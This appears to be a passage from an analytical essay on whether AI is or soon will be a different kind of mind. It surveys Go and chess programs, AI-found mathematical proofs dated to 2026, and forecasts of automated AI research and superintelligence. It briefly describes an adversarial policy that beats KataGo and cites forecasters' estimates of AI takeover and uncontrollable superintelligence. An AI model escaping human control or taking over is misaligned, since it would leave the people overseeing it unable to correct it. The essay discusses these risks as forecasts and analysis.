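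Go professionals then had years to study such programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a strong Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice, and counted a smaller gap as a better decision. By this measure, human play became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded in that position before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Since a program evaluated the moves, "better" partly means "closer to what a program would do", although programs now beat people so reliably that their evaluations are a good guide to strong play.

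In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer such knowledge deliberately. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The researchers searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from the ones it rejected. They kept only the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts.

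Four players is a very small sample, and practice may account for some of the gain. The researchers had also filtered out whatever a second network could not learn, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's chess a human student would be unable to learn. Still, both studies suggest that experts can learn at least some of these machines' new ideas by studying examples.

A failure gives better evidence of a different kind of mind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until too late, although a good amateur would see it coming and no human who plays at KataGo's level has such a weakness. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin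 Pelrine, an amateur who had learned the technique, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

These programs can only play board games, and many people therefore don't count them as minds we could encounter. Defenders of the view that the encounter has already happened mostly accept this and point to language models instead.

### General systems

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in Noema magazine. They compared models such as ChatGPT with ENIAC, a 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although its successors soon far surpassed it. They considered the leading models general in the topics and tasks they could handle, in their languages and kinds of input, and in their ability to learn a new task from instructions.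 In their view, people resist this conclusion because they distrust the tests, favour a rival theory of AI, believe humans are exceptional or worry about the economic consequences.

Their claim was much more about breadth than skill. On the scale Morris and colleagues proposed at about the same time, it amounts to claiming only "Emerging AGI", the level of an unskilled person.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. They first reject requirements that we don't impose on each other, such as being perfect, being good at everything or outdoing all other people. They also argue that a mind doesn't have to resemble a human one to count as intelligent. They then point to performance, including a trial of Turing's imitation game in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the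 human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people.

Critics reply that abilities this uneven don't amount to general intelligence. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Chen and colleagues answer that every human has gaps too. This answer is convincing for expertise, since a brilliant chemist may know no law, but less so for abilities that nearly every adult has, such as remembering last week. A gap of that kind makes the system less like us, though it counts against human-level ability only under some definitions.

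Another objection is that language models wait for instructions, so people are using a tool and not meeting anyone. Chen and colleagues don't think intelligence requires initiative, and a system that only answers questions could still answer them brilliantly. But their argument is about intelligence, and they deliberately leave out resemblance to humans. Their evidence from the imitation game even counts against an encounter, since most of the judges could not tell whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

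### Mathematics in 2026

Whether AI can prove a theorem is easier to settle than whether it has general intelligence, which tends to depend on definitions. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, thought in 2022 that AI was a long way from even filling in the details of his informal proofs. In his post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs themselves within five years. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to more than 370 open problems at once. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow reckoned that his field had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades, even though the AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it tried.

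That plainly shows great capability. It would also be evidence of unlikeness if mathematicians found the reasoning foreign, and journalists have sometimes written as though they did. In July, after AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, Fortune (2026) described AI as "reaching places where the human mind can't follow". But a human can follow a counterexample by checking it. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg thought the result was just the sort of thing AI should be able to do, and he distinguished between proving a statement and finding one case that refutes it.

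The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is a better test, because it needed a new algorithm. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis said that any method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. As Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm replaces *c* with a constant times

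log log *n* / √(log *n*),

which gets as close to zero as you like when *n* is large enough. It gets there very slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is still 1 at 65,536 variables, no better than trying everything, and falls to a half only at 2^256 variables. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers that engineers already use.

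Although the method was strange at first, human experts quickly understood and reworked the result, with help from the same kind of system that had produced it. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a month later. Mazor and Pass credit themselves with the main ideas, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions.

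Something similar happened with the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI's October release settled. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one needed none, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

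In November a researcher at the startup Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain over ordinary ones on certain problems. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) also used AI models to help them organise the argument into four main steps and connect each to existing literature.

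In a comment that OpenAI published about one of its earlier proofs, and that Physics World repeats, the number theorist Arul Shankar credited AI models with "original ingenious ideas". Mathematicians say the same of each other, and an original idea can still be recognisable. This praise places the systems among very good mathematicians and gives no reason to think of them as alien.

Gasarch's experience was a little closer to that of the commentators in Seoul. The work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (square tables of numbers) grows roughly as *n* to some power. In August 2026 the best known power was 2.37117, so doubling *n* multiplied the work by about 5.2. In October OpenAI lowered the power to 2.25, which cut this to about 4.8. Gasarch expected either a further improvement or a lull long enough to persuade him that 2.25 was the limit. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections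 on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he says it never occurred to him that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal, as OpenAI did in November. He had misjudged which questions could now be answered, but he understood both the question and the answer.

The Navier–Stokes proof of September looks inhuman mainly in how OpenAI produced it. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. They found a way for the equations to break down, in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The approach is related to work by human mathematicians. Quanta Magazine describes how, in 2013, the mathematicians Hou and Luo simulated a way in which the related Euler equations might break down. Scientific American reported an allegation by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that OpenAI took on the problem after learning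 of a method that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using on a related one. OpenAI denies it. Whoever is right, the dispute suggests that the method is familiar to human mathematicians, who don't usually argue over who had a method first unless they recognise it.

### The Riemann proof

The hardest case to classify is the Riemann hypothesis, which says roughly that prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be the "Move 37" moment for mathematics. Even Dan Williams (2026), who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the proof might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

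Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The code runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean that humans have written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that the proof is correct, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

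In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede use "proof" for something that mathematicians should be able to grasp, share and learn from. They therefore deny that an AI proof nobody can follow achieves anything worth having. Their complaint is about the value of the result, but it could also support the view that the encounter has already happened, since such a proof is what one might expect from an alien mathematician.

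However, proofs can be unreadable for more ordinary reasons. Alpöge worked in haste and had no readable version to publish. He first said the written argument was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that he had padded it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the true figure at 60,000 and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary. Humans also write proofs that other humans can't follow. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a landmark in his field. Irit Dinur's far clearer version came more than a decade later. We can therefore conclude very little from mathematicians' failure to understand the Riemann proof after a couple of weeks.

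The parts of the argument that mathematicians know so far are a mix of familiar and surprising ideas. Alpöge says it descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used on an analogous problem in the 1960s, but he expects one of Claude's suggestions to astonish his colleagues. The proof uses theta lifts, a known technique for carrying a highly symmetric function from one mathematical setting to another. To handle the primes up to a number *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge marvels at this but adds that it could hardly have been anything else, much as Go players came to accept move 37.

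In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure whether AI proofs range more widely than human ones. He sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, more than any other, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields, also the highest share. The comparison is rough because it sets two AI-assisted proofs against three human ones, sorts the steps automatically by the names of files and results, and includes whatever padding Alpöge left in.

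Zador likens the approach to Deep Blue's deep search of possible chess moves, except that in mathematics the search also has to be wide. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. As far as anyone can yet tell, it needed only the connection. If Zador is right, the system differs from a human mind in how much mathematics it can search at once, though a specialist could learn to follow each step. That difference is real, because no human has read the literature of every field. But a finished proof is only indirect evidence of how the system found it, and studies of what happens inside language models provide more direct evidence.

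Alpöge probably came closer to an encounter than anyone else in this story. He knew he was working with an AI. He chose the problem and supplied an early idea, as people do when they use a tool, but he also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which few people would say of a tool. He works for the company that makes Claude, so his awe is not impartial evidence. Whether he met something unlike a human mathematician, or only a better one, depends largely on what other mathematicians make of the proof. One of them has released a human-written proof of under 1,000 pages after more than a decade of work. If it is correct, people could have got there without AI. If Alpöge's proof can be shortened to a few hundred pages of recognisable number theory, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was shortened to 18, it will look like the work of an extraordinarily well-read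 colleague. The case for a different kind of mind will be much stronger if specialists who have mastered every step still find the long chain of lifts bizarre.

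## The view that it will come by about 2028

When Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician chose the problem and supplied an early idea. Forecasters who expect far more capable AI by about 2028 think AI systems will soon choose their own problems, starting with AI research.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known scenario for how this could happen. In it, AI takes over all coding at the leading AI company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's podcast interview *50* (2026) that people often talked about AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and the team wanted to fill that gap. Not all of the team expected events to move so fast. Scott Alexander told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning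 there is roughly a one-in-five chance of progress at least that quick.

### From coding to everything else

The argument begins with coding because AI companies do much of their research by writing software, and computers can check many of the results. If AI did all the coding, researchers could set up far more experiments, but they would still have to wait for computers to run them. Their choice of experiments would then matter much more.

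Choosing well takes research taste. An AI with better taste than the company's staff would learn more from the same computers, and at some point the company could leave research to AI altogether, which is the SAR milestone. The automated researchers could then work on whatever AI still did badly, until it was at least as good as people at virtually all cognitive work (TED-AI). Each stage should speed up the next, because the AI available at the time helps to build its successor.

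Two problems could delay TED-AI without delaying AC. A company might automate all its coding but lack the computing power to test its ideas. Or it might build an excellent AI researcher that is mediocre at jobs where feedback takes years to arrive.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project turned this argument into equations to date the milestones. The central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a company uses ten times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. In the model, AI becomes more capable as effective compute rises.

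The coding stage adds together the work of human programmers and AI agents. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, and the timing of full automation depends heavily on the curve's shape. Full automation would come soon after the first big gains if the tasks are of similar difficulty, but if a few kinds of task are much harder than the rest, AI could do most of a company's coding for years before it could do all of it.

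In the research stage, better taste means more progress from each experiment. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate that a top researcher's taste is about four times as valuable as a median researcher's. They disagree more about how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, a rate that strongly affects the time from AC to superintelligence. On the model's scale, Kokotajlo puts it at 3, Halstead at 2.69 and Lifland at 2.3.

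The last stage is takeoff, the climb from automated research to superintelligence. Better taste speeds up research, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so further progress takes more work. If a company takes six months to double the efficiency of its training methods, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the first ten doublings take a little over two years. If each later doubling takes 25% longer instead, the first ten take more than 16 years. With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 version gave a 38% chance that improvements in taste alone would produce the accelerating kind of takeoff.

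Very fast takeoffs are less likely in the August 2026 version of the model. In earlier versions, a company benefited from a better method immediately, whereas in reality it has to train a new AI system first.

### Three trends for dating the Automated Coder

To predict when AC will arrive, the forecasters need to know how much effective compute it requires. Nobody knows, so they extend a trend they can observe today and estimate what level it will have reached when AI can do all the coding.

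They began with the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, publishes these measurements. If an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland estimated every 4.5 months. Both had previously said 5.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings AC about six months closer at his new rate. His median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

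An impressive model is a rather weak reason to cut a requirement by two-thirds. By August, the group said it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does.

The forecast also depends on whether the doublings speed up. The forecasting model published alongside *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A critic who writes as titotal objected in 2025 that this curve had little justification and fitted the historical data badly. Such a curve also reaches infinity on a fixed date, and today's abilities have surprisingly little effect on the forecast. The table below shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, if the first doubling takes five months.

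| Time horizon today | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1 second | 114 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that can only do one-second tasks is less than a year behind one that can do hour-long tasks. Both have an infinite time horizon after 50 months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded a few mistakes and paid titotal $500, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, with median dates for full coding automation roughly three to five years later than before. The project attributed most of the shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, so titotal's objection to the shape of the curve probably explains only a small part of it. The new model still has a setting for how much easier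 or harder each doubling gets. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement about accelerating growth among the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method, which is one reason they looked for alternatives.

An alternative is to extrapolate from revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI into one score. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship to estimate a company's annual revenue when it first achieves AC. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, and nobody knows what AC-level revenue would be. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

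They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 2x means that programmers work twice as fast. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but it is much clearer what level of uplift would amount to AC.

### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. The simplest version of the method assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a steady rate:

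months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)].

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, this is about 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028. The table below varies these inputs.

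| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4x today | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2x today | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.2x today and a doubling time of 12 months | 6.57 | 79 | March 2033 |

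Every row but the last uses figures that the forecasters discuss. The last row's 12-month doubling time is invented to show how much depends on the recent rate of growth continuing. Someone who thinks AI barely helps programmers today can still expect AC before 2030 if they think the gain doubles every five months, but not if they think it doubles once a year.

The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose average estimate of their own uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, which the company was using by then, was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further to 5 months, partly because colleagues had the impression that growth was slower.

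People may overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate by the same factor, this would affect the estimate of today's uplift much more than the doubling time, but if they exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows, it would distort both. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thinks this is too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Careful people could therefore estimate today's uplift at anywhere from almost nothing to fourfold, which makes it a weak basis for a forecast to the nearest month.

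The full model adds changes in computing power, in staff numbers and in the speed of research itself. The forecasters then adjust its results by hand. These were their final forecasts for AC in August, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
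| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agree on how soon AC could come but disagree on how long it could take if something goes wrong, with Lifland and Kokotajlo 40 years apart. Lifland allows for a shortage of good training data and for unnoticed mistakes in the model. He also chose a later date than the 2025 model did for a similar milestone, 2030 instead of December 2028, and he now thinks his date looks more accurate. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%.

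Kokotajlo became more confident because the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date. He also had a rough check from the pace of events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put this at about 65%, later 75%, of the pace in the scenario. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing, but might still have leaned towards its existing views. The agreement would be more convincing if three people who disagreed had each supplied one method.

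### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress much less, because research also needs computing power, which productive employees don't create.

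All the authors now think that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, gave an SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median for AC, an easier milestone, was January 2030. Both new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the authors are calling for AI companies to pause together and for governments to follow with an international agreement.

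The group used several methods:

| Method | When an SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the inputs |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
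| Extend the rate at which each ECI point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year ago |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an accelerating takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

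Most of the simpler methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates are too late if the argument for acceleration is right. Methods that use employees' estimates of their own uplift could give dates that are too early. The methods are also less independent than they look, because most rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. An error about what is happening inside Anthropic would affect several rows.

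The February 2027 date, only three months after the update, deserves particular caution. The group ran the existing model many times with different inputs and discarded the runs that did not match the acceleration it had just inferred, which left very few. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7-fold or more by November.

Discarding the other runs is the right way to update if the model is sound and the world is one of its rare fast cases. But if it gave what happened a low probability because part of the model is wrong, the surviving runs have the same flaw. The authors looked for an explanation and could not reach a firm conclusion. When they also required runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because that implied slower growth than in most of the surviving runs.

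The surprise still counts in favour of earlier dates. Progress was faster than the model allowed for, and extending the recent trend in a straight line gives an SAR in 2027 even without the model's more speculative parts. But the size of the change is a reason not to put much weight on any one date. In 2025 the group moved its median dates for automating coding years later, it has moved its forecasts earlier in every update since, and another surprise could move them either way.

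### Other forecasters

Several people outside the group expect something similar, although they define it differently. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

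Christiano's estimate makes superintelligence within a year less likely than not. If the chance were one in three every year, to take an illustrative figure, the median would fall in the summer of 2028. In response to the worry that an AI that does research might be poor at other work, he argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be far more than people could compete with, partly because it would be good at learning from experience in the real world. He puts the risk of AI taking over within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

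Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has spent a year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn limits its usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He agrees with the sceptics about present systems but believes recursive self-improvement can bring superintelligence within a few years. He also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. This matters for the revenue method because a company approaching AC should be selling something increasingly valuable, unless it is keeping more of its computing power for research.

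Kokotajlo debated the dates with the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion will more likely than not produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. They agreed that their estimates are not hugely different and that a plan is necessary on either one. Someone deciding whether to prepare would act much the same at 20% as at 50%.

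Shane Legg of DeepMind puts the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%. This is a much weaker claim than the same forecast for TED-AI would be, because minimal AGI only has to do what most people can do and could still fall far short of top experts. Any TED-AI would almost certainly qualify as minimal AGI, so anyone who accepts the top of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for TED-AI by the same date should consider minimal AGI at least 65% likely.

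Demis Hassabis expects AGI slightly later. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reports that in October he shortened his estimate from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. His June estimate, which he gave with a margin of one year, meant roughly mid-2029 to mid-2031. The start of his range therefore moved about eight months earlier and the end about twenty.

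According to the same report, one reason was progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. In February it announced a system more than twice as accurate as its predecessor, AlphaFold 3, at predicting how drugs attach to proteins in the hardest cases. This is evidence about one field, whereas the forecast is about general ability. In April he had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck.

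Reports of the interview also differ on what he is forecasting. 澎湃新闻 gives his definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A system that still couldn't form lasting memories might meet Kanchwala's description but not the stricter definition, and the time between meeting the two could be longer than the one-year range of his forecast.

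The writer Zvi Mowshowitz shares much of the AI Futures Project's reasoning but is more cautious. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also suspects that many of the November revisions were late corrections, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was moving.

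He gives a wider range of dates because, when growth is exponential and the measurements are noisy, a small error in the growth rate can shift the forecast arrival date a lot, as the uplift table shows. He concludes that people need one plan that works if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and another that works if it doesn't. His position is easier to defend than a confident forecast of 2027, because he takes the recent acceleration seriously without relying on a model that has just failed to predict it.

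### Forecasts of capability alone

These forecasts estimate when AI will reach certain levels of capability, but they don't cover how unlike a human mind it would be. The AI Futures Model represents effective compute, uplift and research taste as quantities, and measures taste against human researchers. If AI's reasoning became much stranger but its results stayed the same, the model's dates would not change.

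Christiano's definition adds that people could not compete with the system or control it. This condition concerns the system's power, and an army of very fast, human-like experts might be just as hard to control. Hassabis's definition mentions the human mind only to specify which abilities the AI must have. Mowshowitz warns that people use "timelines" for several different events and lists six, ranging from the development of a particular capability to the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and finally to everyone's death. Recognising an unfamiliar mind is not one of them.

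The public might also not encounter an SAR until months after the forecast date, because the company that built it might keep it in-house. The researchers whose work it was taking over would be the first people able to judge how strangely it thinks.

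## The view that it is many years away

An AI could take over AI research and still do badly at most other work. Some people who accept that AI is advancing fast therefore still expect it to take many years to surpass human experts generally. Ege Erdil thinks that within a year AI will beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But Patel reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

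### From AI research to other work

The AI Futures Model treats the step from an SAR to TED-AI as one more stage of AI research. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that people who expect later dates usually dispute this step. They think an automated researcher would still need data from outside AI research, and much of that data is slow to collect. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered only AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about anything beyond it. Tadepalli also doubts some of the acceleration figures, but this argument would hold even if they were all correct.

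Part of the difficulty is checking the results. A program usually passes or fails its tests within minutes, but a school that tries a new way of teaching history may wait years for results, and even then people can argue about what caused them. Tadepalli finds it plausible that such hard-to-check tasks will hold AI back, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate.

The effect already shows up within computing. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from early 2026, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's task suite. The researcher had expected a factor of about 4, and thought the true factor could be well over 100.

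When a task's results are easy to check, companies can train AI on it more easily, and the AI can check its own work as it goes. In software, it can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat. A bad decision along the way rarely ruins the result, because the tests expose it. In the researcher's own trials, AI did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on each of two large software projects. On a hard AI research task, it made only about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a week, mostly because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing between them.

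If ease of checking matters this much within computing, AI could be much further behind in fields where results take years. That is an extrapolation, since Redwood Research did not measure anything outside computing. Even a large gap does not necessarily mean a long delay, however. A 20-fold gap is about 4.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap about 6.6, so the delay depends on how fast the time horizon grows on the harder tasks:

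| Doubling time on harder tasks | Years to close a 20-fold gap | Years to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Kokotajlo's estimate for METR's tasks) | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 24 months | 8.6 | 13.3 |

These figures are how long AI would take to do as well on the harder tasks as it does today on the easy ones. The Redwood researcher thinks AI's taste and judgement are improving much more slowly than its general ability to do tasks. One possible reason is that they depend mainly on pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of data), where progress may be two or three times slower than AI progress overall. That would put the doubling time at 8 to 12 months, which would mean a delay of several years but not decades.

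The same findings led the researcher to raise their estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. They had underestimated AI, and fast, cheap software work also speeds up AI research. Their median forecasts were still early 2031 for AI that a leading company would value above all its human AI researchers, and about mid-2034 for TED-AI.

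ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built the difficulty of checking into a model derived from the AI Futures Project's. He divides research taste into two skills. One is finding small experiments whose results hold up at full scale, which a company can check by running the larger version. The other is knowing whether a better score means a better AI in real use, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve at the AI Futures Project's rate, the model gives TED-AI in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029.

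A delay of 20 months is surprisingly small for such a large handicap, because in this model faster research also speeds up the growth of the slow skill. But hospitals and courts would produce evidence at their usual pace however fast AI research went. Bodkin quotes Tom Reed's argument that the data for superintelligence in most fields outside coding will come only from deploying AI throughout the economy, which, if correct, would make 20 months too short.

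Patel has given the most detailed reply to the argument about checking. The critic Cindy Wu told him that turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't game is most of the work of making AGI. He answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that new learning methods tend to spread beyond the problem they were made for. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

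He also disputes that better data must come from specialists in other fields. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the progress in pretraining than architecture did, and the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers had found better ways to filter it and generate artificial examples.

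This is a good answer to the view that an SAR would improve AI only at AI research. It is less convincing for fields where nobody has recorded what works, because filtering can't recover evidence that was never in the data. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and is betting that this would be enough to fill such gaps.

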